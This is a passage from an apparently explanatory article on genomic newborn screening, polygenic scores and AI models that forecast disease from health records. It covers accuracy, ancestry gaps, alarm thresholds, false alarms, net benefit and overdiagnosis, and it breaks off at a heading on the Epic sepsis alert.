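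University College London is evaluating the study independently. Its *Generation Study Process and Impact Evaluation* (2025) reports that 18,533 babies born between April 2024 and October 2025 had taken part. Screening found a suspected condition in 65 of them (0.35%), and doctors had confirmed the condition in 26 (0.14% of all participants). The other 39 may not all be false positives, because some families may still have been waiting for tests. If doctors confirmed no more cases, the positive predictive value would be 40%. The evaluation had not yet published counts of false positives, uncertain results or missed cases.

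The rate of suspected conditions stayed level as the study grew. By March 2026 it had recruited 52,000 babies and returned 36,000 results, of which 128 (0.36%) indicated a possible condition (Digital Health, *Major genomics data study hits recruitment milestone*, 2026). The Genomics Education Programme tells NHS staff to expect a rate of 1%, about three times as high, and to arrange the usual genetic tests if a baby falls ill after a clear result (*The Generation Study*).

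UCL's figures give a reason for that advice. In a national group of 548,526 children, doctors diagnosed similar conditions in 0.7% within a year of birth, about five times the confirmed rate in the study. The comparison is rough and can't show how many cases sequencing misses, because a hospital code may cover illnesses with other causes as well as the genetic form.

The benefit to a single child can be large. Doctors found a hereditary eye cancer in one baby within weeks of birth, although the baby had no symptoms and no family history, according to Genomics England's *25,000 babies join groundbreaking Generation Study*.

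### The GUARDIAN study in New York

GUARDIAN sequences DNA from the dried blood spots that New York collects for standard newborn screening. It found a far higher share of babies with a genetic condition than the English study did. Of its first 4,000 babies, born between September 2022 and July 2023, 147 (3.7%) screened positive and 120 received a diagnosis, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *In Pioneering Study, Gene Technology Outperforms Standard Newborn Screening Tests*. Standard screening found 10 of those 120. At most 27 of the positives were false alarms, so the positive predictive value was at least 82%.

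Most of this difference comes from G6PD deficiency, an enzyme deficiency that can make red blood cells break down after exposure to certain medicines or fava beans. Clinical Lab Products reported that 92 of the 120 children had it. Parents can help a child avoid the triggers, and many people with the deficiency never become seriously ill. England's study does not include the condition. Without those 92 children, GUARDIAN's diagnosis rate would be 0.7% of babies instead of 3%. That is still about five times England's confirmed rate, but GUARDIAN uses a different list of conditions, and some English families may still have been waiting for tests.

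GUARDIAN now tests for more than 450 treatable conditions and aims to reach 100,000 newborns, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *The GUARDIAN Study*. GUARDIAN's published outcomes still come mainly from the first 4,000 newborns. BRIDGES-NBS, a federally funded US project, is preparing to add sequencing to state newborn screening and had chosen seven sites by January 2026, according to Genomes2People.

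In July 2026, meanwhile, the government announced that England would add spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, to routine screening for all babies (Department of Health and Social Care, *Every baby in England to get life-saving genetic test from birth*, 2026). The disease suits a genetic test because nearly all cases involve the loss of one gene, SMN1. Kaplanis and colleagues searched 75,582 genomes for that loss and found it in eight people. Three had a confirmed deletion and the other five had muscle symptoms, so there was no sign of a false positive.

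### How a polygenic score works

A polygenic score is a weighted sum. For each variant on a list, software multiplies a weight (w) by the number of copies the person carries (x), which is 0, 1 or 2 because people inherit one set of DNA from each parent:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weights come from studies that compare the DNA of many people with and without a disease. A variant gets a positive weight if it is more common in people with the disease and a negative weight if it is less common.

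Suppose a polygenic score uses three variants with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.05, and a person has 2, 1 and 1 copies of them. The score is (2 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.1) + (1 × −0.05) = 0.45. If the weights are natural logarithms of odds ratios, as they usually are for diseases, the person's odds are e^0.45, or 1.57, times the odds at a score of zero. If someone with a score of zero had a 10% chance of the disease, or odds of 1 to 9, this person's chance would be about 15%. Real scores use from a few dozen to more than a million variants.

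Even a useful score leaves most future cases outside the high-risk group. Suppose each increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, multiplies the odds of an uncommon disease by 1.6. The 10% of people with the highest scores would then have about twice the average risk, but they would account for only about 21% of cases.

A polygenic score adds most to a prediction when the other information is weak. *Explainable machine learning aggregates polygenic risk scores and electronic health records* (Gao, Chiariglione and colleagues, 2023) tested this for Alzheimer's disease on 457,936 UK Biobank participants. Among people aged 40 and over, age and sex alone gave an AUC of 0.81, because older people are much more likely to develop the disease, and adding polygenic scores raised it to 0.85. Among those aged 65 and over, who were closer in age, age and sex gave only 0.56,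 and adding the scores raised it to 0.72. Alzheimer's is a favourable case for polygenic scores because one gene, APOE, has an unusually large effect. All the participants were white, so the results may not hold for other groups.

### Why scores work less well for some ancestries

Fatumo and colleagues (2022) estimate that 86% of the people in the studies that supply the weights have European ancestry, about 1% have African ancestry and less than 1% have South Asian ancestry.

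The variant in a score is often only a marker near the one that affects the disease. Nearby stretches of DNA tend to pass from parent to child together, but the combinations of variants they carry differ between populations. Suppose a marker has a weight of 0.2, and 95% of its copies sit beside the harmful variant in the population that researchers studied. If only 40% do so in another population, the marker's weight there should be about 0.08, but the score still uses 0.2. The score will also miss harmful variants that are common in the second population but too rare in the first for researchers to detect. Differences in diet, income and medical care can change a variant's effect as well.

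Privé and colleagues (2022) built polygenic scores for 245 traits from people of British ancestry in UK Biobank and tested them on other participants. The scores explained about 65% as much of the variation among people of Indian ancestry as among people of British ancestry, 49% as much among people of Chinese ancestry and 18% as much among people of Nigerian ancestry. All the participants lived in the United Kingdom and went through the same tests, so differences between health systems or laboratories can't explain much of the gap. Ding and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy falls steadily as a person's ancestry becomes more distant from that of the people whose data were used to build the score, even within groups that researchers usually treat as uniform. A single correction for each ethnic group would therefore not remove the problem.

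Average scores also differ between populations for reasons unrelated to disease, so a cut-off set for one group can flag too many or too few people in another. This matters for England's planned trial of combined heart risk scores, which the government intends to extend to everyone in Our Future Health, as the Progress Educational Trust reported.

Rare variants raise a related problem, because a database with few people from a population can't show which variants are common and harmless there. Kaplanis and colleagues said they did not understand well how their filter's accuracy might differ for people of non-European ancestry.

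### AI models that read DNA

Most variants that laboratories can't classify are rare, so there are few patients to learn from. AI models estimate a variant's effect without waiting for more patients. They learn which changes have persisted through evolution across species and human populations, how proteins fold, or how stretches of DNA behave in laboratory experiments.

Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense scores missense variants. Cheng and colleagues (2023) applied it to all 71 million possible in human proteins and classed 32% as likely pathogenic, 57% as likely benign and 11% as uncertain. They set the cut-offs so that 90% of the likely pathogenic and likely benign calls would agree with ClinVar, a public database of expert classifications. That test used variants that experts had already classified, and a much larger share of those are harmful than of the variants in a healthy baby.

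In an invented example, a baby has three harmless, rare missense variants in screened genes where one faulty copy is enough to cause disease. If a model wrongly flags one harmless variant in 20, the baby has a 14% chance of at least one false flag. By comparison, the Generation Study expects to report a variant in fewer than 1% of babies. Its software looks for known harmful variants and clear gene damage instead of using AI scores, so it misses many unlisted missense variants. AI scores could recover some of those, but only with strict cut-offs and a confirmatory test.

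Variants in different genes are also hard to compare, because damage to one protein may be fatal while damage to another is barely noticeable. Orenbuch and colleagues (2025) built the model popEVE to put variants from all genes on one scale of severity. They tested it on data from about 31,000 families of children with severe developmental disorders. In 98% of the cases where doctors already knew the cause, popEVE ranked the causal variant as the most damaging. Such a ranking is valuable for a sick child with no diagnosis. But a healthy baby's genome also has a most damaging variant, so this result doesn't show how often popEVE would raise a false alarm.

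AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, covers the roughly 98% of the genome that doesn't encode proteins. It reads up to a million DNA letters at a time and predicts how a change would affect the activity of nearby genes and how cells process those genes' instructions. In Avsec et al. (2025), it matched or beat the best other tools in 24 of 26 tests of variant effects. These tests measure molecular changes, and the company said it had not designed or validated the model for predictions about an individual's genome.

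The standard guidelines for classifying variants treat such computer predictions as one piece of evidence, alongside evidence from patients, families and experiments, so a prediction alone does not settle a classification. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* describes a newer model, FuncVEP, whose scores feed into software that applies those guidelines. Its developers then looked for links between 509 immune-system genes and illnesses in UK Biobank, grouping variants in several ways, including by that software's classifications. Of the 200 links they found, 85 matched the main disease already known for the gene and 54 matched known complications. Another 50 were new, and doctors would need further evidence before using them to warn anyone.

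## How a model turns a medical history into a forecast

The genome stays the same, so any change in a person's forecast over a lifetime has to come from age and the medical record. Delphi-2M forecasts from these with very little else. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues built it from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, 2025). GPT-2 estimates which word is likely to come next in a text, and they adapted it to estimate which diagnosis a person is likely to receive next, and when. They trained Delphi-2M on the records of 402,799 UK Biobank participants and kept back those of another 100,639 to check its forecasts.

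### A life as a list of dated codes

Language models cut text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In Delphi-2M, a token is usually a diagnosis code paired with the person's age, in days, when the code first appeared. The model covers 1,256 diagnoses and death. It also takes in a person's sex and rough levels of body mass index, smoking and drinking, but does not predict them.

Mina's first 31 years would make a short list: female at birth, J45 (asthma) at seven and O24 (diabetes in pregnancy) at 31. The list would omit her broken wrist, because the model leaves out injuries, as well as her vaccinations, prescriptions and blood tests. It also would not show whether her diabetes began before or during pregnancy. O24 covers both cases, and only the longer code O24.4 separates them, but Delphi-2M uses just the first three characters of each code.

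In a medical history, the gaps between events matter as well as their order, because two diagnoses a week apart may belong to one illness, while the same two diagnoses 20 years apart may be unrelated. Shmatko and colleagues therefore replaced the part of GPT-2 that marks each word's position with one that marks the person's age at each event. The new part represents age using sine and cosine waves of different lengths, which gives nearby ages similar values. If several diagnoses share a date, the model can't use one to predict another, since the record doesn't show which came first.

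The model calculates new risks only when it reaches a token. A man with no diagnoses between 20 and 50 would keep a 20-year-old's risks for 30 years. To prevent this, the researchers scattered "no event" tokens through every history, about one every five years. A doctor could also add one at today's date to get a current forecast.

### From codes to rates

Delphi-2M stores each token as a list of 120 numbers and adds a similar list for age. It then passes the history through 12 layers of calculation. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every earlier token a weight and blends the tokens according to those weights. A past cancer can keep a large weight for years, while a past case of sepsis soon loses most of its influence. The result is a new list of 120 numbers that summarises the history so far.

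To find the risk of one disease, the model multiplies each number in the summary by the matching number in that disease's list and adds the products to get a score, s. The disease's rate per day is e^s. A score of −10 gives a rate of about 0.000045 a day, or 0.0166 a year, which is a 1.6% chance of the disease within a year.

The model treats all the possible next events as runners in a race. If λⱼ is the rate of event j and Λ is the sum of all the rates, then:

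chance that j comes next = λⱼ / Λ

chance of any event by time t = 1 − e^(−Λt)

Suppose only three diseases were possible, with yearly rates of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. The total rate is 0.035. The first disease has a 0.02 / 0.035 = 57% chance of coming next, the second 29% and the third 14%. The chance that at least one of them appears within a year is 1 − e^(−0.035), or 3.4%. If the rates stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be 30%, but most rates rise with age.

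Training sets the rates by comparing them with what happened next. If disease j arrived after a wait of t, the two parts of the model's training penalty add up to:

penalty = Λt − ln λⱼ

The first term grows when the model gives high rates to diseases that didn't occur during the wait, and the second grows when it gives a low rate to the disease that ended the wait. In the example, if the second disease occurs after two years, the penalty is 0.07 + 4.61 = 4.68. A rate of 0.1 for that disease would have cut the penalty to 2.55, but a rate of 5 would have raised it to 8.44. For a group of people with similar histories, the total penalty is lowest when the rate equals the number of cases divided by the years of waiting, so twenty cases in 1,000 years give a rate of 0.02. The output can therefore serve as an estimate of how often a disease occurs, as well as a ranking.

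### How accurate Delphi-2M is

Delphi-2M's average AUC was about 0.76 among participants held out of its training. This AUC compares people of the same sex in the same five-year age band, so the model got no credit for ranking an 80-year-old above a 50-year-old. Predicted rates closely matched observed ones. The AUC for death was 0.97, but for about 3% of diagnoses the model did no better than chance. For some diseases, including asthma, medical history added little to predictions based on age and sex.

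Part of the 0.76 comes from illnesses that doctors were already investigating. A more exact diagnosis often follows a first one within weeks, so it is easy to forecast, but the forecast is of little use for prevention. When the researchers used only entries from at least ten years before a diagnosis, the average AUC fell to 0.70. In a stricter test, with a one-year gap between the last entry and the period they checked, the average was 0.69 in UK Biobank and 0.67 in Danish records.

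Delphi-2M predicted heart disease, stroke and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors already use, and it predicted death better. It predicted diabetes less well than a single blood marker, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months and is also used to diagnose the disease. Delphi-2M could not have accounted for the success of Mina's diet course, because it has no token for a blood result and its training data include only one weight reading per person. Shmatko and colleagues suggest adding blood tests, prescriptions, genomes and data from wearable devices.

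### Simulated futures

A 20-year forecast has to update the rates as new diseases occur, because a heart attack at 62 changes the risks at 63. Delphi-2M does this by simulation. It draws a random waiting time for each disease from that disease's rate, adds the earliest one to the history and calculates new rates. Repeating these steps produces one possible future.

Shmatko and colleagues simulated one future from age 60 for each of about 63,600 people and compared it with what had happened. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, against 12% to 13% for a forecast based only on age and sex. After 20 years, the share was below 14%. Although most of the simulated diagnoses were wrong for individuals, the simulations came close to the whole group's actual disease rates at ages 70 to 75, so they could help a health service plan how many specialists it will need.

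To estimate one patient's risk, a model can simulate many futures and count how often the disease appears. This works badly for rare diseases. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a patient has ten times that risk, or one in 1,000. If the model simulates 100 futures, there is about a 90% chance that the disease appears in none of them. The patient's estimated risk would then be zero, the same as almost everyone else's.

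Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, get more from each simulation by keeping the probability that the model gave the disease at every step, even when something else happened. One of their two methods bars the disease from the simulated future and then combines the step probabilities:

risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a disease does not occur in a simulated future but had probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.1% at three steps, that future gives a risk of 0.4%, whereas simple counting would give zero. On hospital data, the two methods typically needed 2.5 to 3.4 times less computation to match the accuracy of 100 ordinary simulations, and over 80 times less for the rarest outcomes.

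*EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) predicts outcomes without simulating patients' futures. Its model takes a patient's history and a question in a fixed format, such as whether a certain code will appear within 30 days of discharge, and returns a probability. It ranked patients better than a simulating model on the two larger of three hospital datasets and about equally well on the smallest, with roughly 580 times less computation. The improvement in ranking was largest for rare outcomes, but the simulating model drew only 20 futures per patient, which puts it at a disadvantage for those outcomes.

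### Adding genetic scores

Delphi-2M does not use DNA, but Aladynoulli, published in *Nature* in July 2026, combines diagnoses with 36 polygenic scores. Its developers used data on more than 683,000 people from UK Biobank, a Boston hospital group and All of Us, an American research programme, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (2026). Some of the medical histories covered 52 years.

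The model reduces 348 diseases to 21 "signatures", patterns of illness that tend to occur together and may share a biological process. Mass General Brigham's *A New Model Reveals Hidden Disease Signatures and Predicts Health Outcomes* reports that the signatures were very similar in all three groups of people. Each person has a mix of signatures, which shifts as new diagnoses are added. A person's risk of a disease is the average of its risks under each signature, weighted by that person's mix.

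Suppose a 60-year-old man's mix of signatures is 50% cardiovascular, 20% inflammatory and 30% everything else, and the yearly chances of a heart attack under these signatures are 3%, 1% and 0.2%. His yearly risk is 1.5% + 0.2% + 0.06%, or about 1.8%, and a doctor can see that most of it comes from the cardiovascular signature. Delphi-2M's 120 numbers have no such labels. Some signatures also fit known genetics. For example, people with familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form of high cholesterol, had more of the cardiovascular signature.

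For breast cancer within one year, Aladynoulli had an AUC of 0.782, against 0.549 for the Gail model, a long-established calculator. For coronary heart disease within one year, the figures were 0.89 for Aladynoulli and 0.68 for the pooled cohort equations, an American calculator, according to Eric Topol's *Sarah Urbut*, a newsletter post named after the paper's lead author. These comparisons give Aladynoulli an advantage, because the Gail model estimates risk over five years or more and the pooled cohort equations over ten, and because a record can contain signs of a disease that doctors are about to confirm. The ten-year results are a better test of early warning. Aladynoulli also beat the pooled cohort equations, QRISK3 and a newer American calculator over ten years, according to Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Clinical Risk-Assessment Model Predicts Future Diseases Based on Existing Patient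 Data*.

Dana-Farber Cancer Institute also says the model predicts colorectal cancer in the coming year with very high accuracy, which could help doctors act while the disease is still preventable. But colorectal cancer usually takes years to grow, so a tumour diagnosed within a year is probably there already. A colonoscopy could find the tumour earlier, which is valuable, but would probably be too late to prevent it.

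Topol writes that Aladynoulli was more accurate than Delphi-2M, while ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Aladynoulli's developers see the two as complementary.

The published AUCs are for records and polygenic scores combined, so they don't show how much the polygenic scores add. In *Cross-biobank generalizability and accuracy of electronic health record-based predictors*, Detrois, Hartonen and colleagues (2025) studied the two separately in 845,929 people from Finland, the United Kingdom and Estonia. For each of 13 common diseases, they calculated a polygenic score and a score from past diagnoses. They excluded diagnoses from the two years before the forecast began, as well as closely related diagnoses, such as abnormal blood sugar when forecasting type 2 diabetes.

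The two scores carried largely independent information. For eight of the 13 diseases, using both predicted new cases better than the polygenic score alone. This shows what records add to a genetic score, but a health service that already has the records needs to know how much the genetic score adds to them before deciding whether to pay for sequencing. The clearest figure for that so far is the gain for Alzheimer's disease in the previous section, which is an unusually favourable case.

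Detrois and colleagues also found that the scores based on diagnoses often rose with the number of different diagnoses on file, so a high score may partly reflect how often someone sees a doctor. After the researchers adjusted for this number, the scores still improved forecasts for 11 of the 13 diseases in the British data, but for only four in the Estonian data.

### Models that repeat old diagnoses

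Delphi-2M's training data include each diagnosis only once, when it first appears. Ordinary records list a chronic disease again at many visits, so a poor model can look excellent by predicting diagnoses the patient already has.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients already have diabetes and will get a diabetes code again at their next visit, while another ten will get one for the first time. A program that copies old diagnoses gives the 100 a high risk and everyone else a low one. Its AUC for predicting a diabetes code at the next visit is 0.95, but its AUC is 0.5 among the 900 people who don't already have diabetes, the only ones who could benefit from a warning.

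*Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) describes RAVEN, a model built to avoid this. RAVEN learned from the records of about 900,000 patients of NYU Langone Health in New York and predicts the whole contents of a patient's next visit, including diagnoses, medicines and laboratory results. During training, a code counts for less the more often it has already appeared in the patient's history. In the version the researchers chose, a diagnosis has full weight the first time it appears, half the second time, a quarter the third time, and so on.

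To check whether the weighting helped, they measured the share of correctly flagged patients who were flagged at or before their first diagnosis. For heart attacks, the strongest version of the weighting nearly doubled that share. Accuracy across all codes, old and new, tended to fall, as expected for a model that gets less credit for copying. On records from Stanford, however, the version without the weighting did best for four of six diseases.

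The main test covered seven diseases, including dementia, heart failure and pancreatic cancer. The researchers left out people who already had the disease and ignored cases in the first year. RAVEN's average AUC was 0.78 for two-year forecasts and 0.75 for five-year forecasts. It had no training for any particular disease, yet it roughly matched models trained separately for each one (0.77 and 0.76). Simple facts can produce a high AUC. RAVEN's 0.91 for prostate cancer, for example, comes partly from ranking men above women. For heart failure in people aged 45 and over, RAVEN reached 0.81, against 0.74 for a model that used little more than age, sex, ethnicity and how often people had visited.

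RAVEN's scores rank people well but are poor probabilities. The model scored each person's risk over one, two, three, four and five years. A true risk can't fall as the period gets longer, because anyone who falls ill within two years has also fallen ill within five. But for every disease, the score dropped at least once in more than half of the forecasts. A simple correction, fitted on other patients, removed most of the gap between predicted and observed rates at two and five years without changing the ranking.

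In the same work, performance stopped improving beyond about 144 million adjustable numbers, but kept improving as the models were trained on more patients. Delphi-2M, which was trained on fewer people and used a much simpler vocabulary, performed best with about two million adjustable numbers.

### Questions in ordinary language

Some models let a user name the disease to forecast. Sina's *Fabian Theis 团队新作* (2026, in Chinese) describes RisQ, a model from the Technical University of Munich and Helmholtz Munich that accepts a disease and a period, such as stroke within 12 years. A language model turns the disease's name into numbers, so diseases with related names start with similar numbers. RisQ also reads diagnoses, medicines, blood tests, lifestyle, environment and genetic data. On UK Biobank participants outside its training data, its average AUC was 0.79 for one-year forecasts and 0.76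 for ten-year forecasts. Both were higher than those of Delphi-2M, which uses far less information.

Learning many diseases together helped most with rare ones, as measured by the C-index, which resembles the AUC but also accounts for when people fall ill. For the rarest fifth of diseases, the C-index was 0.75 for the joint model and 0.52, close to guessing, for models trained on one disease at a time. RisQ can also forecast kinds of disease that were absent from its training, but only slightly better than a forecast from age and sex (0.67 against 0.63).

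Other researchers give general language models a patient's notes and ask what will happen. *Future Querying* (Willems, Butterworth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on notes from intensive care patients. Only two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, answered slightly more than half of the questions correctly, as judged by another AI model. The questions were open-ended, so guessing would get fewer than half right. However, software wrote the questions from later reports, so a question about a complication could hint that it had occurred. After extra training, small models that a hospital can run on its own computers, without sending the notes elsewhere, answered 43% to 46% correctly.

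A doctor usually needs a probability more than an answer in words. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) wrote yes-or-no questions using only earlier notes, such as whether a patient would need dialysis before leaving hospital. Before training, their model ranked events fairly well, with an AUC of 0.70, but its probabilities were so far off that its average squared error was no better than if it had given every event a 25% chance. After training on the outcomes of 6,400 such questions, its AUC rose to 0.80 and the average gap between predicted and observed rates fell from 13 percentage points to four. The test had only 500 questions, and the authors work for the company whose training method they used.

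Both studies forecast the course of patients who were already seriously ill, often only days ahead, which is a different task from warning a healthy person ten years early. The RAVEN study also tested Google's medical language model MedGemma on long-range forecasting, giving it each record as text. MedGemma's average AUC over two years was 0.66, compared with 0.78 for RAVEN. Shmatko and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of model, with a chatbot explaining in words a forecast calculated by a model like Delphi-2M.

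### Why a forecast does not show what would prevent the disease

Forecasting models learn which events tend to come before a disease. Some of these events cause the disease, some are early signs of it, and others share a cause with it. All three kinds can improve a forecast, but avoiding an event helps prevent the disease only if the event is one of its causes.

In one UK Biobank participant, a series of digestive diagnoses raised Delphi-2M's estimate of their pancreatic cancer risk 19-fold just before doctors found the cancer at age 68. Some of those illnesses may have been early effects of the tumour. If so, treating them would not have prevented the cancer, but the rise in estimated risk would still have been a good reason for a scan. A forecast can help doctors decide whom to examine even when nobody knows why the risk is high.

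Shmatko and colleagues caution against reading the model's links between diseases as causes that doctors could use to change a person's future. They measured how strongly each diagnosis affects the forecast of every other, and the effects were often symmetrical, so that disease A raised the forecast for B about as much as B raised it for A. This supports their caution, because causes seldom work equally in both directions. They attribute the symmetry to the model storing diseases that occur together as similar lists of numbers.

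Past treatment can also mislead a model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a system that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that sent them home because of the forecast would have taken away the care that made their risk low.

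A treatment that lowers a person's risk can also raise their forecast. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people on blood pressure tablets have a stroke within ten years, compared with 40 of 1,000 people who don't take them. A model will correctly forecast a higher risk for people with the prescription. But doctors prescribe the tablets for high blood pressure, and without them 130 of the first group might have had a stroke. Anyone who stopped taking the tablets to lower their forecast would raise their actual risk.

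Newer models make it easier to mistake a forecast for the effect of a treatment, because users can ask them questions that sound like "what if". EveryQuery accepts conditions, such as the chance of readmission given that the patient doesn't die in hospital. A user could ask for the chance of a heart attack given that the patient starts a statin. The answer would describe similar patients whose doctors chose to prescribe statins, and those patients may differ from the rest in ways the record doesn't show. Topol nevertheless presents what-if scenarios for lowering a person's risk as part of the promise of such models, and Willems and colleagues list simulated treatments among the possible uses of theirs. A model trained only to forecast can't support either use by itself.

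Evidence about causes has to come from elsewhere. The most reliable source is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, so the groups differ in little else. Genes can offer a natural version of such a trial, because people inherit them before any illness or habit begins. In the RisQ study, people with variants that disable the gene SLC22A12 had a lower predicted risk of gout. Some gout drugs block the protein that this gene encodes, so the genetic evidence is consistent with how those drugs work. Most of the links in a forecasting model lack this kind of support.

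The people at highest risk do not always gain the most from a proven treatment. Suppose a treatment lowers one group's risk from 40% to 38% and another's from 15% to 8%. Treating 100 people from each group prevents two cases in the first and seven in the second, but a system that ranks patients by forecast risk would prioritize the first group.

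## When a risk score becomes an alarm

The software alerted Mina's GP to her 22% risk of diabetes because it was above her health service's alarm threshold of 15%. With a threshold of 25%, the same forecast would have stayed in her file. The software only compares each risk with the threshold, so forecasts of 16% and 60% trigger the same alarm unless the message gives the figure.

### Who sets the threshold

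The right threshold depends on what happens after the alarm. Suppose treatment brings a benefit B to a person who would otherwise fall ill, and does harm H to a person who would have stayed well. Treating someone with risk p is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two sides are equal at the threshold t, which gives:

t / (1 − t) = H / B

If the benefit is nine times the harm, t is 10%. A 10% threshold therefore means accepting up to nine needless treatments for each useful one, and Mina's 15% means accepting nearly six. If doctors can do nothing about a disease, B is zero and no forecast is high enough to justify an alarm, unless the patient wants to know for other reasons, such as planning.

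These weights are medical judgements, and doctors disagree about them. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between an extensive operation and a conservative one. Clinicians from several countries chose thresholds for the extensive operation between 5% and 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 needless extensive operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, up to three for every two necessary ones.

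Developers sometimes avoid choosing the alarm threshold themselves by letting software find the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues reject this method because it treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets the risk level at which GPs should offer statins. It lowered the level from 20% to 10% in 2014, which made millions more people eligible without any change in their health. Each hospital usually sets its own threshold for alerts. A lifelong warning system would need a threshold for every disease and every action, with a lower one for a blood test than for an operation.

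### One million adults, one disease

Suppose a health service runs a model on one million adults to forecast a disease that 0.5% of them will get within a year. The model has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of the 5,000 people who will fall ill, it flags 4,000 and misses 1,000. It also flags 5% of the 995,000 who will stay well, which adds 49,750 false alarms. Only 4,000 of the 53,750 people it flags will develop the disease that year, a positive predictive value of 7.4%.

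Even perfect sensitivity would raise the positive predictive value only slightly, to 9.1%. Raising specificity to 99% instead would cut the false alarms to 9,950 and lift the positive predictive value to 29%, because nearly all the errors come from the much larger group of people who will stay well.

A second test can also remove many false alarms. If everyone flagged has a blood test that detects 90% of cases and clears 95% of people without the disease, 3,600 true alarms and about 2,490 false ones remain, so the positive predictive value is 59%. This assumes that the blood test's errors are unrelated to the model's.

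The example assumes an optimistic level of accuracy. If the risk scores of future cases and of everyone else follow bell curves of equal width, 80% sensitivity with 95% specificity requires an AUC of about 0.96. Delphi-2M's AUC averaged about 0.76 among people of the same age and sex. Under the same assumption, a model with that AUC would catch only about 26% of future cases at 95% specificity.

### A thousand diseases at once

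False alarms add up when one system monitors for many diseases. Suppose it has a separate alarm for each of 1,000 diseases, all with 99% specificity. For a person who will get none of these diseases, each alarm has a 1% chance of going off wrongly, so this person receives ten false alarms on average. If the errors were independent, only about one such person in 23,000 would receive none.

In practice, false warnings would cluster, because smoking or obesity raises the forecast for dozens of diseases together. Some people who will stay well would get 30 warnings and others none, although the average would still be ten. Each recalculation can add more warnings, because a minor diagnosis or a coding error could raise someone's risk from just under a threshold to above it.

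A specificity of 99.9% would lower the average to one false alarm, but many more cases would be missed. On the bell-curve assumption, a model with an AUC of 0.76 would catch about 9% of future cases at 99% specificity and 2% at 99.9%. Leaving out diseases that nobody can prevent or treat early would remove many false alarms without missing more cases of the others.

### Net benefit

Counting false alarms does not settle whether a model is worth using, since one early cancer diagnosis may justify many needless blood tests. Net benefit puts both on one scale, using the threshold to set the exchange rate:

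net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of people, TP the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms and t the threshold. A policy of warning nobody has a net benefit of zero.

In the example of one million adults, if the action after an alarm justifies a threshold of 5%, each false alarm does 1/19 as much harm as a true alarm does good. The net benefit is (4,000 − 49,750/19) / 1,000,000, or about 0.0014, which is equivalent to finding 1,382 cases per million with no false alarms. If the action is more harmful and justifies a threshold of 10%, each false alarm does 1/9 as much harm as a true alarm does good. The net benefit is then about −0.0015, so warning nobody would be better.

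*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives the rule behind this change of sign. Net benefit is positive exactly when the positive predictive value, here 7.4%, is higher than the threshold. A model also has to do better than treating everyone, which it does exactly when the disease rate among unflagged people is below the threshold. In the example, 1,000 of the 946,250 unflagged people fall ill, or 0.11%. The alarm is therefore worth having for actions that justify a threshold between about 0.1% and 7.4%, which might include a blood test but probably not preventive surgery. For more drastic actions, the health service could flag only people with higher scores, but it would miss more cases.

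Poor calibration can make a useful alarm harmful. If a model overestimates risk, people with a low true risk cross the threshold and pull the flagged group's disease rate below it. Hoessly also cautions that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold does not reflect the harms and benefits of a specific action. The net benefit formula counts every true alarm as a success, which overstates the benefit if the treatment does not work or the disease would never have caused trouble.

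### Overdiagnosis and lead-time bias

Overdiagnosis means finding a real abnormality that would never have harmed the person. Further testing doesn't rule it out, as it would a false alarm. For example, a biopsy confirms a cancer, a surgeon removes it, and the patient believes the surgery saved their life. Doctors can't tell which patients would have been fine without treatment, so researchers have to detect overdiagnosis by comparing groups.

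Lead-time bias makes survival after diagnosis look longer only because the diagnosis came earlier. Suppose a man is diagnosed with lung cancer at 67, after developing symptoms, and dies at 70. If a scan had found the cancer at 62 and treatment had made no difference, he would still have died at 70, but he would count as a five-year survivor.

The Mayo Lung Project, an American trial that began in 1971, shows both effects. It randomly assigned 9,211 male smokers, in nearly equal groups, to either chest X-rays and sputum tests every four months for six years or ordinary care with advice to have the same tests once a year. Doctors found 206 lung cancers in the screened group and 160 in the other. About 33% of the lung cancer patients in the screened group were alive five years after diagnosis, compared with 15% in the other group. But 122 men in the screened group died of lung cancer, compared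 with 115 in the ordinary-care group.

If screening had only found cancers sooner, the comparison group should have caught up once its slower cancers caused symptoms. Marcus and colleagues (2006), in *Extended Lung Cancer Incidence Follow-up in the Mayo Lung Project and Overdiagnosis*, found that many years later the screened group still had more lung cancers, 585 compared with 500. Some men in the comparison group had X-rays too, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. But newer scans do save lives. In a large American trial published in 2011, yearly low-dose CT scans cut lung cancer deaths by 20% compared with X-rays.

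Forecasts made ten years ahead are more prone to lead-time bias, so the fair measure is how many people die or become disabled among everyone the system monitors. Overdiagnosis can also make a model look more accurate than it is. People the model flags have more tests, the tests find more harmless disease, and each new diagnosis counts as a correct forecast.

### The Epic sepsis alert

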